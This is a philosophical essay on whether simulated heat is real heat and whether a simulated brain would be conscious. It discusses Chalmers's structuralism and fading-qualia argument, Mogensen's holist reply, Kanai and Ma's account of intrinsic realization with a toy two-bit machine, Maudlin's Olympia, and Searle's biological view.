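In words, there are two quantities, φ and ψ, such that when two bodies touch, ψ passes from the body with more φ to the body with less until both have the same φ. A structuralist holds that this sentence, once it includes the rest of thermal physics, has the same content as the original. It does not depend on what φ and ψ are made of. In the argon box, φ could be the average ½mv² per atom and ψ the energy the program adds up.

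This gives a realist another way to tell a simulation from a novel. The hot block in a simulation acts on the cold one, while the word "furnace" on one page of a novel has no effect on the word "warm" on the next. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) makes this point about electrical oscillations in the brain. He thinks a simulation would reproduce the structure of the oscillations and not merely represent it, at least at some level of abstraction. A flow of heat seems no harder to reproduce than an oscillation.

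### A sandpit with the structure of a furnace

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that any collection of things can be given a particular structure, provided the collection is the right size. Suppose a theory of the furnace amounts only to the claim that some quantity has certain values in each of a million small regions at each second. We could match each of a million grains of sand to one of the regions and pair it, at each second, with the number a thermometer would show there. In logic, any pairing of things with numbers counts as a quantity, so the sand satisfies the description. If our theories describe only structure in this sense, then both a simulation and the sand have the structure of a hot furnace.

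Structuralists now mostly respond by giving up *pure* structure. Chalmers lets a Ramsey sentence include "cause", "law", "natural" and words for experience. "Natural" excludes gerrymandered properties, such as one I could invent for the sand by writing a long list. The sand then fails, because the number paired with one grain has no effect on the number paired with its neighbour a second later. The argon passes, at least as far as causes are concerned.

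I'm not sure that it passes the test of naturalness.

The property that plays the role of temperature is an average of numbers stored in binary across thousands of memory cells, and the operating system may move those numbers to other cells while the program runs. An engineer who examined the chip without knowing the program would be unlikely to identify this property. Beisbart's objection to complicated and conventional mappings applies here. If "natural" excludes such properties, the solution to Newman's problem rules out simulated heat as well as the sand.

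A structuralist can reply that temperature is only an average in a real gas too. It may be better to rely mainly on causation. Chalmers holds that a machine implements a computation only if its states affect one another in the same pattern as the computation's formal states, and would still have followed that pattern if they had been different. Whether ordinary chips meet this requirement is also disputed.

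The philosopher Daniel Stoljar objects that a description of the world's size and causal structure could be true without the relevant physical claims being true. Chalmers replies in *Spatiotemporal Functionalism v. The Conceivability of Zombies* that many structural realists accept the view Stoljar rejects, that physical descriptions describe only size and causal structure. Chalmers's own view is less vulnerable to the objection because experience helps fix what words like "space" refer to.

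### Temperature without moving atoms

Even a causal structure can be too easy to find. Join two water tanks with a pipe near the bottom, and water runs from the tank with the higher level to the other until the levels are equal. Read φ as the water level and ψ as the water, and the toy theory of heat is true of plumbing. The full theory has to contain more, and physicists have a definition of temperature that supplies much of it:

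1/T = dS/dE

Here E is a system's energy and S is its entropy, which is Boltzmann's constant k times the natural logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements the system can have. So 1/T measures how quickly the possible arrangements multiply as the system gains energy.

When 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ J, the average kinetic energy of a single atom at 300 K, moves from a large block at 1,200 K to another at 300 K, the pair ends up with about three times as many possible arrangements as before. The hot block has fewer arrangements, but the number for the cold block grows by a larger factor. If all arrangements are equally likely, net energy will almost always flow from hot to cold until 1/T is the same for both blocks.

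For a thin gas of N atoms, the number of arrangements grows as E to the power 3N/2. That makes 1/T equal to 3Nk/2E, which rearranges to E = (3/2)NkT, the formula that the argon program uses. But the definition also works where nothing moves around. Consider N atomic magnets fixed in a crystal, each pointing either with a magnetic field or against it, where turning one against the field costs an energy ε. If n of them point against the field, there are N!/(n!(N − n)!) arrangements, and for large numbers

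1/T = (k/ε) ln((N − n)/n)

When a quarter of the magnets point against the field, kT is about 0.91ε. The magnets have no kinetic energy to average, yet they could be in thermal equilibrium with a gas at the same temperature. This is a good example for a structuralist because the gas and the magnets are made differently and store energy differently, but share a relation between energy and the number of arrangements.

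The argument that simulated heat is real because it behaves like heat may prove too much, since money can behave the same way and nobody thinks that money is heat. Physicists have studied a toy economy in which people meet at random and trade random sums, nobody can go into debt, and the total amount of money never changes. Money spreads out among the people as energy does among molecules, with the average per person corresponding to kT. If a rich economy is connected to a poor one, money flows from rich to poor until the averages match.

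Requiring E to be energy would rule out money, but a critic of simulated heat can use the same requirement against the argon box. Doubling every stored velocity quadrupled the gas's energy without adding corresponding energy to the chip. A command can't create real energy, so whatever the program is adding up isn't energy in the host's world.

A structuralist will treat energy in the same way as temperature. Ramsey's method replaces all of a theory's terms together, so the simulation must also contain something that plays energy's role. Money in the toy economy doesn't, since it never speeds anything up or holds anything together. The argon program's E comes much closer. It depends on the same speeds and forces that determine how every atom moves, and it stays constant, apart from small numerical errors, unless somebody interferes, as with the doubling command. To someone living in the box,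 that command would seem to break the laws of physics.

### Two people who say "heat"

None of this implies that anything that plays the heat role, in any possible world, is heat. In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Chalmers describes himself as a *realizer functionalist* about space. Applied to heat, this means that the word "heat" refers to whatever plays the heat role in our world. We can know by reflection that heat is what plays that role. But when we talk about other possible worlds, the word still refers to that same thing, even if something else plays the role there.

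The usual comparison is with the word "water". Putnam imagined a Twin Earth whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is made of a different chemical, XYZ. If we discovered that our own lakes had contained XYZ all along, we would say that water is XYZ. Since our lakes actually contain H₂O, the liquid on Twin Earth isn't water, although people there are right to call it "water" in their language.

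Chalmers makes the same distinction about simulations. If we *are* in one, we have hands, and they are made of bits. But if we are not in one, then we would have had only virtual hands if we *had been*. Likewise, heat is digital if we are in a simulation. If we are not, heat is what our physicists say it is, and any simulation we run contains something else that plays the role of heat.

When a lifelong inhabitant of a simulated world says "the furnace is hot," they are talking about a digital property, which the furnace has. When we say that the simulated furnace on our laptop is not hot, we are talking about the property that our own stoves have, which the simulated furnace lacks. Both statements are true, just as two people on a phone call can both be right when one says "it's raining here" and the other says "it isn't raining here." On Chalmers's account, nearly everything Searle claimed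 about fire is therefore true of simulations that we run ourselves.

What a word refers to also depends on the speaker's history. Chalmers imagines being connected one day to a simulation that gives him the experience of gambling in Las Vegas. His belief that he is in Las Vegas is false, because he means the city outside the simulation. A newcomer who calls a simulated fire hot makes the same mistake. If the newcomer stayed for thirty years, it is hard to say when "hot" would start to refer to simulated heat.

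According to Prospect's *Where simulation ends and reality begins*, Chalmers thinks that "real" can mean five things: that something exists, has causal powers, doesn't depend on anyone's mind, isn't an illusion, or is a real instance of what people take it to be. He argues that virtual reality indistinguishable from ordinary life would pass at least four of these tests. For simulated heat, the last test causes most of the difficulty. A simulated furnace passes it if the simulation's inhabitants take the furnace to be hot in their sense of the word, but not if a newcomer takes it to be hot in ours.

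Pointing out that inhabitants of a simulated world speak a different language removes one part of the dispute, but it does not settle whether their word "heat" refers to anything. A fictionalist can say that it is like "phlogiston", which referred to nothing. A realist will compare it to "heat" as used by believers in caloric, who were referring to something real even though their theory of it was false.

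It is also unclear whether the word "temperature" changes its reference at all. Chalmers thinks some words, such as "friend", "action", "cause" and "computer", don't, so an inhabitant's friends are friends in our sense of the word. Physicists apply "temperature" to gases, magnets and light, so it seems more like "friend" than "water". If so, the simulated gas has a temperature in our sense, provided its energy is energy in our sense.

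A realizer functionalist about energy will say that simulated heat is not real heat, because our word "energy" refers to what plays the energy role in our world. But one could define energy by its role alone, much as Chalmers notes that one can define mass as a disposition to resist acceleration. On that definition, a furnace simulated on a laptop could be literally hot, and Searle would be wrong to deny it.

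### Virtually red and virtually hot

If the simulated furnace isn't hot in our sense, we need another word for what it is. Chalmers (2018), in *The Virtual and the Real*, argues that virtual objects are digital objects, not fictions. But a virtual apple looks red and the data structure in the computer isn't red, so how can they be the same thing? According to Declos in *Virtual properties*, Chalmers answers that both are *virtually red*. An ordinary apple is red because it causes reddish experiences in people who look at it in normal conditions, and a data structure is virtually red because it causes such experiences in people using a working headset.

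This definition needs changing for heat. Ordinary headsets deliver sights and sounds, not warmth, so a furnace in a headset game gives nobody a burning sensation. Sensations are also a poor guide to temperature, since a steel spoon and a wooden one at the same temperature feel quite different. Ney's *On Phenomenal Functionalism about the Properties of Virtual and Non-virtual Objects* (2019) challenges defining any properties by the experiences they cause. In Declos's account of her view, shape is a particular problem because a thing's geometry is what makes it round.

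Declos therefore offers an alternative condition, on which something is virtually F in an environment if it causes F-like experiences in users there, or if it plays a part in that environment like the part ordinary F-ness plays in ours. The argon is virtually hot in the second way. A game furnace that only subtracts health points is probably not virtually hot in either way. Declos similarly counts a virtual door that doesn't open as a picture of a door.

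Declos defends virtual properties against four objections. Manuel Rebuschi doubts that the account can cover everything, since there seems to be no distinctive experience of being a primary color, or of one thing buying another. Declos replies that roles needn't involve experience. In a game, "A gives x to B" could mean that x moves from A's inventory to B's. This treatment seems to suit heat well, since heat also passes from one body to another.

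Schuppert objects that this view will produce too many properties. A roll of film isn't red or square, but it causes reddish and squarish experiences when someone projects it, so the view seems to require "filmic redness" too, and then another redness for every new technology. Declos answers that photographic film records the ordinary colours of whatever was in front of the camera. That doesn't explain *Toy Story*, whose green dinosaur was never in front of a camera, but there he says that the picture on the screen is simply green. He admits that other technologies might still cause the problem.

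Schuppert also argues that the theory makes users wrong about nearly everything. Someone who sees a virtual tomato and later a stop sign will say that they are the same colour, and people who use an IKEA app compare virtual sofas with real coffee tables. If virtual and ordinary properties differ in kind, these comparisons are mistaken. Declos thinks that experienced users learn to see virtual colours as virtual, and that any remaining comparisons are loose talk. Treating the comparisons as mistaken is a fairly serious problem for the theory in the case of colour and size. For heat it seems to be the right result, because the simulated gas and the computer room have no common temperature scale.

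The last objection, again from Rebuschi, adapts a problem that Frank Jackson raised for a theory of perception. If virtual properties are only tendencies to cause experiences, then there is no difference in virtual properties between a red circle beside a blue square and a blue circle beside a red square, because both scenes cause reddish, roundish, bluish and squarish experiences. Declos replies that the properties belong to particular virtual objects, so the circle is virtually red in one scene and the square is in the other. This seems right, but it assumes that virtual objects exist, which fictionalists deny.

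### Hotness in the Garden of Eden

Many people will still feel that something is missing from a simulated fire. Chalmers tries to explain where this feeling comes from. We seem to experience an apple as having a simple, primitive redness spread over its surface. He calls this *Edenic* redness, or Redness with a capital, because things would have had it in the Garden of Eden. Science gives us good reason to think that no apple is Red, but apples are still red in the ordinary sense because they have whatever physical property plays the role of redness.

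The same seems to be true of heat. A fire feels as if it contains a quality like the warmth we feel when we hold our hands out to it, but physicists find only molecules and radiation. Our fires lack Edenic Hotness whether or not we are in a simulation. Chalmers argues that a simulated world is therefore no worse off in this respect than the world modern physics describes.

According to Chalmers, Terry Horgan treats space differently from colour. For colour, Horgan accepts something like Chalmers's account, on which our experiences are always false but our judgements are often true. But he thinks we are directly acquainted with spatial properties in experience, and that Edenic space is the space we actually live in. On his view, a brain in a vat attributes these spatial properties to things that don't have them.

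This affects heat because argon atoms have to move to have kinetic energy, and they need space to move in. If a simulation contains no space, nothing in it moves. The magnets in the crystal may partly avoid this problem, since they have a temperature without moving around, although they still have to be in contact with something.

Chalmers replies that space as we experience it is Euclidean, fundamental and the same for every observer, whereas space in physics is non-Euclidean, relative and quite possibly not fundamental. So space, too, is not as we experience it, yet it is still true that Michael Jordan is over six feet tall. Horgan also claims that digital properties aren't eligible to be what our spatial words refer to, partly because people in a simulation don't perceive real objects. Chalmers answers that they perceive digital objects, and finds the supposed limits on eligibility unclear.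 This disagreement is much the same as the one about phlogiston, and neither side has a rule that would decide it.

Christopher Peacocke objects to the appeal to roles. He imagines a world with two dimensions of space in which sounds affect each other only if they are close in pitch, and can move in pitch as a hurricane moves across a map. Pitch then does much of what a third dimension of space would do, but Peacocke says it isn't one. The toy economy raises the same difficulty for heat, because money does much of what energy does but doesn't make anyone warm.

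Chalmers answers in part that a realizer functionalist can agree about a merely possible world, where something could play the space role without being space. He thinks the relevant case is one where we discover that *our* third dimension has been pitch all along, and that pitch causes our experiences of depth or height. He thinks we would then say that space is partly made of pitch, which seems plausible. He finds the case less clear if pitch affects only how things move and interact, not how they look or feel.

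Peacocke thinks adding experience to the role makes the account circular, because we cannot say what a spatial experience is without mentioning space. Chalmers answers that spatial experiences are experiences of Edenic space, and that the role picks out ordinary space as whatever causes them. The parallel answer for heat would be that a sensation of heat presents Edenic Hotness, and that ordinary heat is, among other things, what normally causes such sensations.

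That explanation uses experience to say what heat is, but Chalmers doesn't explain experience in the same way. He traces structuralism to Galileo and Descartes, who moved colours and similar qualities out of the physical world and into the mind. He also holds that no purely structural description logically guarantees that anyone is conscious. The right structure could therefore make a simulated fire hot, as the simulation's inhabitants use the word, without logically guaranteeing that it feels hot to anyone.

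## The view that a simulated brain would be conscious, and what that requires

Chalmers (1995) argues in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that a simulated brain would be conscious. He thinks a law of nature connects experience with organization, much as a law of nature makes masses attract each other, though logic guarantees neither. This is a form of *functionalism about consciousness*, the view that the right organization is enough for consciousness, whatever the system is made of. If this view is true, an accurate enough simulation of a person with a hand in a furnace contains real pain, whether or not the furnace is really hot.

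### Calculators, stomachs and toothpaste

A simulated calculator really calculates. If someone enters 7 + 5 and it shows 12, the answer is as good as one from a physical calculator, and even Juul accepted this. A simulated stomach, however, does not digest real food.

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, Chalmers (2011) offers a way to explain the difference. He calls the pattern of interaction among a system's parts its *causal topology*. The pattern stays the same if we move the system, stretch it, or replace a small part with one made of a different material that does the same job. An *organizational invariant* is a property that survives every change that preserves this pattern.

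Most properties aren't organizational invariants. An aeroplane on the ground can have the same causal topology as it had in the air, but it isn't flying. If someone gradually replaced the parts of a digestive system with pieces of metal that interacted in the same pattern, it would eventually stop breaking down food. A tube of toothpaste stops being one when somebody refills it with peanut butter. Calculating is an organizational invariant, because a device adds if its states lead from 7 and 5 to 12, and likewise for other sums, whether it's made of gears or transistors.

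A simulation with the same causal topology as its target therefore has all the target's organizational invariants, and only simulates its other properties. Calculating is an organizational invariant and being wet is not, so Searle's rainstorm example applies to minds only if being conscious is like being wet. Chalmers groups hurricanes, digestion and temperature with wetness.

Temperature fits less well than the other two. He says that specific physical elements play a defining role in it, which is hard to reconcile with the magnets in the crystal. Temperature on our kelvin scale is not an organizational invariant, since the argon program can run on a cool chip. But which of two simulated blocks is hotter seems to depend only on how they interact.

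Some mental properties are easy to classify. If learning is defined by its causes and effects, anything with the right pattern of them can learn. Knowledge is a partial exception because it also depends on the outside world. Someone who knows that it is raining stops knowing it if the rain stops. Pain is harder to classify because what makes something a pain seems to be how it feels rather than what it does. Chalmers therefore needs a separate argument that experience is an organizational invariant.

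### One neuron at a time

He imagines himself at a basketball game, with bright red and yellow uniforms, a noisy crowd and a throbbing headache. Surgeons replace one of his neurons with a silicon chip that receives and sends the same signals. Then they replace its neighbour, and so on until no neurons are left. He calls the final system Robot. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, and the *fading qualia* argument goes as follows:

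1. Suppose that Robot has no experience, although its chips interact just as the neurons did.
2. A series of systems connects the original person with Robot. Each has one more chip than the last, and all have the same organization.
3. Somewhere in the series, experience either vanishes all at once or fades away.
4. It is very unlikely to vanish all at once, because then one neuron would make the difference between a vivid basketball game and nothing.
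5. It is very unlikely to fade, because then some rational, conscious beings would be wrong about nearly everything they experience.
6. So Robot is probably conscious after all.

Premise 5 concerns someone halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe. If experience fades, Joe sees a tepid pink, hears a distant rumble and feels only a twinge in his head. But he has the same organization as the original person, so he still talks about the bright red shirts and complains about the noise. He isn't drunk or confused, and he differs from someone falling asleep, whose ability to describe the game fades along with their experience.

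Searle imagined that a patient in this position would know what was happening. Doctors hold up a red object, and he wants to shout that he is going blind, but hears his own voice say "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers answers that nothing in Joe's head could hold the new belief, because the remaining neurons are doing what they always did and Searle would hardly attribute horror to the chips.

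Blindness denial, in which people who have lost their sight sincerely insist that they can see, is a harder case for premise 5. Chalmers replies that these people's reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's works perfectly. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) reports the philosopher Ned Block's objection that Joe's introspection is going badly wrong, which naturally counts as a malfunction. Saying that nothing is wrong with Joe because his organization is normal assumes that only organization matters.

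Premise 4 has critics too. Sebastián and Martínez, whose model Mogensen discusses, imagine that the vividness of experience, H, changes over time according to

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

where L depends on how many neurons are active. As L falls to −1/4, the steady value of H falls to about 0.71. If L goes any lower, only H = 0 is stable, so a tiny loss of neurons makes experience collapse. Mogensen points out that they give no reason to think vividness obeys this equation. And H still passes through every value between 0.71 and 0 on its way down, so there would be a time, perhaps a short one, when Joe's experience was faint.

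The argument doesn't require that anyone could make such chips. Peter Godfrey-Smith doubts that other materials could match the timing of living neurons. If only neurons can do what neurons do, Robot is impossible. The principle that organization fixes experience is still true in that case, but we can't use it to conclude anything about silicon.

### A switch between red and blue

Chalmers uses a second argument, *dancing qualia*, to rule out the possibility that Robot is conscious but sees blue where the original person saw red. Red and blue are so different that no one could get from one to the other in ten unnoticeable steps. So if the experience changes from red to blue along the series, there must be two systems that differ in at most a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences.

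Chalmers then imagines installing a copy of the second person's silicon circuit in the first person's brain, beside the neurons that do the same work, with a switch between them. An apple would look red with the switch in one position and blue with it in the other. Surgeons could flick the switch repeatedly while the person stared at the apple, and the person would notice nothing, because noticing would require a change in organization, and the organization stays the same. Chalmers thinks it far more plausible that an attentive, rational person can notice a large change in their own experience. If people can't, he adds, the colours we experience may be changing all the time without our noticing, since the molecules in our neurons are always changing.

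Surgeons could try this in principle, but the result wouldn't show which side is right. The set-up guarantees that the person will report a steady red, so both sides predict it. Chalmers thinks the evidence would still be hard to dispute.

The reasoning also has a gap for simulated brains, because they may run very slowly, and a circuit much slower than neurons can't take over from them. Chalmers suggests using a speeded-up version of the slow system. This leaves open the possibility that speed itself alters experience, but he considers that possibility arbitrary. In *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima argue that the dancing qualia argument equivocates. According to Mogensen, Chalmers now considers the fading qualia argument the stronger of the two.

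### A statue that is half bronze

Mogensen's own reply is that experience doesn't have to either vanish suddenly or fade. Suppose that seeing a vivid basketball game is a certain pattern of activity across a whole brain, much as water is H₂O. Replacing neurons with chips preserves the pattern, but makes it less and less clear that the thing with the pattern is a brain.

He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace its bronze with gold, one tiny piece at a time. Halfway through, there may be no fact about whether a bronze statue is on the pedestal, but there is certainly no bronze of anyone else. In the same way, there may be no fact about whether Joe is having the original vivid experience, although he certainly isn't having a dim one. So nobody in the series is conscious but badly wrong about their own experience, and replacing a single neuron never takes the series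 from definite consciousness to definite unconsciousness.

Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't discover. If so, one particular neuron makes the difference between a brain and a non-brain. Mogensen answers that this needn't be absurd. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over, pressing less hard each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes are just as bright until the writing is too faint to form a sentence. Perhaps whatever carries an experience can weaken in the same way while the experience presents an equally bright world until the end.

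But the surgeons could replace all the neurons for vision first and leave the others alone. Then we might expect Joe to hear the crowd and see nothing, while he goes on praising the uniforms, which is just the sort of error that premise 5 calls implausible. To avoid this, Mogensen relies on *holism*, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. Joe's hearing can't stay definitely conscious by itself, because the overall pattern now runs partly through silicon. (People who go blind from brain damage still hear, because their overall pattern no longer includes sight but still consists entirely of brain activity.)

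A defender of the argument could reject borderline consciousness. It is strange to say there is no fact about whether there is something it is like to be Joe, and both Chalmers and Searle reject such cases. Mogensen answers that consciousness probably evolved gradually, and that anyone who thinks consciousness is brain activity should expect it to have vague boundaries, since the term "brain activity" is itself vague. I think this answer is fairly good.

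Holism is easier to attack, and Mogensen concedes that one can reject it without begging the question. It implies that putting chips in a patient's visual system could make it less definite that she feels her headache, even if every neuron involved in the headache is untouched and fires as before. But Chalmers accepts holism, with some caveats, so he can't easily object to this implication. The main rival view, that local activity in the visual system can be conscious by itself, allows experiences that people can't report, which weakens premise 5. Mogensen admits that there may be other grounds for rejecting holism.

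Mogensen shows that someone who already holds a biological theory of consciousness can keep it without believing anything very odd about Joe. This damages the fading argument, which was supposed to show that such a person couldn't, but it gives us no reason to think that neurons matter.

### From chips to a program

Robot has a chip for every neuron, and each chip acts directly on its neighbours. An ordinary computer that simulates a brain has nothing like this. Chalmers connects the two cases with further steps. He first replaces the neurons with tiny people who pass on the signals, then has one of them take over a neighbour's job and keep notes on the state of each neuron. Eventually one person does everything with slips of paper, as in Searle's Chinese room. Chalmers thinks the brain's pattern of causes would now exist among the marks on the paper, so the experience would survive, but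 it would belong to the whole system and not to the person doing the work.

Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, replies that computation can simulate the causal structure of cognition but can't implement it. To decide whether he is right, we need to know when a computer has a brain's causal structure and when it only contains a description of that structure.

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) try to make this precise by distinguishing four relations. The first, *external simulation*, requires only that an observer interpret the machine's states as standing for the brain's. If a researcher reads the numbers in a computer as voltages across cell membranes, the computer is an external simulation of neurons.

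*Implementation* requires more, and Kanai and Ma define it much as Chalmers does. The machine's states must follow one another as the computation's would under any input or disturbance, not just in one run examined afterwards.

*Intrinsic realization* is implementation in which the states are the machine's own. Each state must make a difference to how the machine behaves when someone interferes with it. An observer can't invent a code that groups physical states into the required ones, as Hilary Putnam's claim that a rock runs every program relies on doing. *Duplication* means copying the material as well as the organization, so a duplicate of a brain would be another brain.

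Kanai and Ma think only intrinsic realization matters for consciousness. External simulation isn't enough, because interpreting a machine as a brain doesn't make it conscious, and duplicating the brain isn't necessary. To realize a brain's organization, a machine must have states, inputs, possible interventions and possible readings that match the brain's one for one. Each intervention on the machine must have effects that match those of the corresponding intervention on the brain. If the brain's organization depends on a body or surroundings, the machine must include counterparts of those too.

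### Four machines with the same output

Kanai and Ma illustrate this with a system of two bits, x and y, and an input bit u. At each step it changes as follows:

x′ = y

y′ = x XOR u

XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1, and otherwise 0. The output is x. Suppose that both bits start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, 0:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
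| x | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first input puts a 1 into y, and then the 1 moves back and forth between the two bits. Nobody thinks this system is conscious, but we can ask which machines realize its organization.

A *recurrent machine* has one register for x and one for y, and overwrites both at every step. An *unfolded circuit* has separate components for the starting state, x₀ and y₀, and for each step after it, x₁ and y₁ through x₄ and y₄ for a four-step run. That makes ten components, and signals pass through them once in one direction. A *lookup table* lists the right output for every possible series of inputs. For up to four inputs it has 31 entries, counting the one for no input yet. A *recording* just stores 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and plays it back.

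If nobody interferes, all four give the same output. Here is what happens to the five outputs if somebody does:

| Change | Target and recurrent machine | Unfolded circuit | Lookup table | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 0 1 0 1 | 0 0 1 0 1 | 0 0 1 0 1 | 0 0 1 0 1 |
| Second input is 1 instead of 0 | 0 0 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 0 1 |
| Set x to 0 at step 2 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 1 |
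| Hold y at 1 from step 1 | 0 0 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 1, if someone fixes y₁, y₂ and y₃ separately | no y to hold | no y to hold |

The recording fails if an input changes. The lookup table handles any inputs but has no working parts that correspond to x and y. The nearest thing to setting x to 0 at step 2 is editing the entry for the inputs 1, 0. That changes one output, but the later entries don't depend on it, so a 1 reappears at step 4, whereas in the target the 1 never returns.

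The unfolded circuit is much closer. It responds correctly when someone sets x at a single step, because x₂ really does affect what comes after it. But no one component plays the part of y throughout, so there is nothing to hold at 1. For this reason Kanai and Ma conclude that only the recurrent machine realizes the full organization of the target. They leave open whether a lasting component like y matters to consciousness. (Critics of integrated information theory also use circuits like this one, in an argument against that theory.)

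Ordinary computers make this verdict harder to defend. They can move stored numbers between memory cells during a run, so a simulated neuron needn't have a lasting physical component either. If y is whichever cell currently holds its value, then the unfolded circuit also seems to have a y, namely whichever component the signal has just reached. Kanai and Ma could reply that the computer, unlike the circuit, keeps a record of where y is and uses it to find y. That is a real difference, but it would be surprising if a person's experience depended on a list of memory addresses.

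### A theorem with little in it

Kanai and Ma prove that consciousness carries over from a brain to a machine under two conditions. Let B be the brain, M the machine, and Q any property that has to do with consciousness, such as being in pain. If M intrinsically realizes B's organization, and Q depends only on that organization, then

Q(M) = Q(B)

The proof is that M and B have the same organization and Q depends only on organization, so Q can't differ between them. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. The difficult questions are whether consciousness depends only on organization, which they assume, and whether they have correctly described what it means for two systems to have the same organization.

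They do show that "it's only a simulation" doesn't prove that a machine isn't conscious, since a machine can simulate a brain and also realize its organization. They conclude that a critic must say what is missing, such as a chemical process or an electromagnetic field, and why it is needed. That is a fair demand on anyone who claims to know that simulated brains feel nothing, but those who claim to know that they feel something have just as much to prove. The theorem doesn't help them, because it assumes the point in dispute, which the fading and dancing arguments try to prove.

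The theorem also requires the simulation to match the brain exactly, which no real simulation will do. A second theorem therefore covers near matches. If the difference in organization is less than ε, the difference in experience is less than Lε, for some fixed number L. Kanai and Ma assume that small differences in organization never make large differences to experience. Without this assumption, a tiny error could eliminate an experience such as pain, so a close match in organization would not guarantee a similar experience.

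They have worked out the definitions only for systems with separate time steps, a finite number of states and no randomness, and it isn't obvious that brains are like that. They also leave the choice of scale for comparing two systems as an open problem. A computer that simulates a brain has one organization at the level of its transistors and another at the level of the simulated neurons, and the second may match a brain's while the first doesn't. They think both organizations could count.

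### Olympia's idle machinery

The recording and the lookup table fail because of what they would do if someone interfered. In 1989 the philosopher Tim Maudlin asked why, if nobody interferes, a present experience should depend on machinery that isn't doing anything, just because it would have done something in other circumstances. He imagined a machine called Olympia to make the point.

The toy system can show the problem. Suppose a recurrent machine, switched off, is attached to the recording of 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, along with a sensor that turns the machine on if any input differs from the expected 1, 0, 0, 0. The combination now gives the right output for every series of inputs, but during the expected run the recurrent machine does nothing. If the same arrangement could be made for a brain in pain, unplugging the recurrent machine would seem to remove the pain without changing anything that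 actually happened.

Kanai and Ma answer that the spare machine was never part of the relevant organization, because facts about what would have happened count only if the parts responsible for them are at work in the actual run. The recurrent machine's register for y is such a part, since the machine reads it and writes to it at every step. Olympia's spare parts are idle, so connecting or disconnecting them doesn't affect whether there is a mind.

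This verdict about Olympia is sensible, but it is less clear that they have justified it. They say idle parts fail their test for a machine's own states, partly because such states must respond systematically to interventions. But the spare machine does respond systematically, since changing an input turns it on. It fails instead because of the extra requirement that the parts be active in the actual run.

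That requirement creates a problem for the recurrent machine. XOR and OR differ only when both inputs are 1, where XOR gives 0 and OR gives 1. On the run in the first table, x and u are never both 1, so we could replace the XOR gate with an OR gate and both registers would go through exactly the same states. But the new machine doesn't realize the target's organization, because it would respond wrongly if x and u were both 1.

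Suppose that the XOR gate is an OR gate with an extra part that acts only when both inputs are 1. In this run, the extra part is idle, like Olympia's spare machine. If it counts as part of the machine's organization, idle machinery matters after all. If it doesn't, the machine lacks the target's organization on this run, even though the same machine passed the test. The same problem presumably arises for brains, because many neurons stay silent during any particular headache.

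Kanai and Ma might say that a gate's power to respond is a real feature of the gate now, even if the gate never uses it. Similarly, a fuse protects a house for years without blowing. I find this plausible for gates and fuses. But it allows unused powers to matter, and Maudlin asked how an unused power could make any difference to what someone feels. So Kanai and Ma's answer deals with spare machinery that we can unplug, but not with the general problem.

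### A town without people

Even if functionalism is true, a simulation can contain a detailed world and no minds. Suppose a programmer simulates a town atom by atom, except for its inhabitants, whose every word and movement comes from an enormous lookup table. Simulated stoves warm simulated kitchens, and a simulated woman who touches a stove pulls her hand away and screams. She answers any question about the pain as a real person would. But the table has no working parts that match the parts of a brain, so she lacks the organization that, according to functionalism, is enough for pain. Simulating the stove more accurately, down to its electrons, wouldn't give her that organization.

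## The view that consciousness needs living matter

Suppose the programmer replaces the simulated woman's lookup table with a neuron-by-neuron simulation of a brain, giving her the organization she lacked. A functionalist now expects the stove to hurt her. Others don't, because they think feeling pain is a process in living tissue, like digestion. Kanai and Ma challenged them to say what the simulated brain is missing. Searle's answer was vague, but later ones are more specific.

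### An artificial heart

Searle takes consciousness to be a biological phenomenon, like digestion or photosynthesis. He thinks that brains cause minds through particular causal powers, and that a program need not have these powers any more than a simulated rainstorm can soak someone. His evidence is that a general anaesthetic makes a patient unconscious by interfering with certain brain processes, and the patient wakes up when some of those processes start again. Chalmers and Searle (1997) argued about this in *Consciousness and the Philosophers*, after Searle had reviewed a book by Chalmers.

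Searle doesn't think that only biology can produce consciousness. If engineers can build an artificial heart that pumps blood, he asks, why not an artificial brain that causes consciousness? Unlike a simulated heart, an artificial heart keeps a patient alive because it moves real blood. Engineers could choose its materials freely because they knew what a heart has to do, but nobody knows what a brain has to do to cause consciousness. Searle says researchers therefore have to begin with things like synapses, ion channels and 40-hertz rhythms, and may later find more general principles that don't depend on biology.

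In *Response to Searle*, Chalmers (1997) objected that Searle's claim that a conscious system needs certain "causal powers" is true but trivial, because these turn out to be the powers to produce consciousness. He agreed that brains cause consciousness, but it doesn't follow that only brains do. Chalmers wanted to know which of the brain's properties are responsible, and by what laws. Searle's synapses and ion channels are sensible places to look, but he gave no reason to think that the ion channels matter more than the brain's pattern of connections.

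Searle did offer a counterexample to functionalism. People with severe Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, can be fully conscious while paralysed. He argued that they have the same functional organization as unconscious people because they behave the same way. Chalmers was clearly right to reply, in a longer answer on his website, that only the behaviour is the same. A great deal goes on inside a paralysed patient's head that doesn't go on in an unconscious person's, and functional organization includes all of it.

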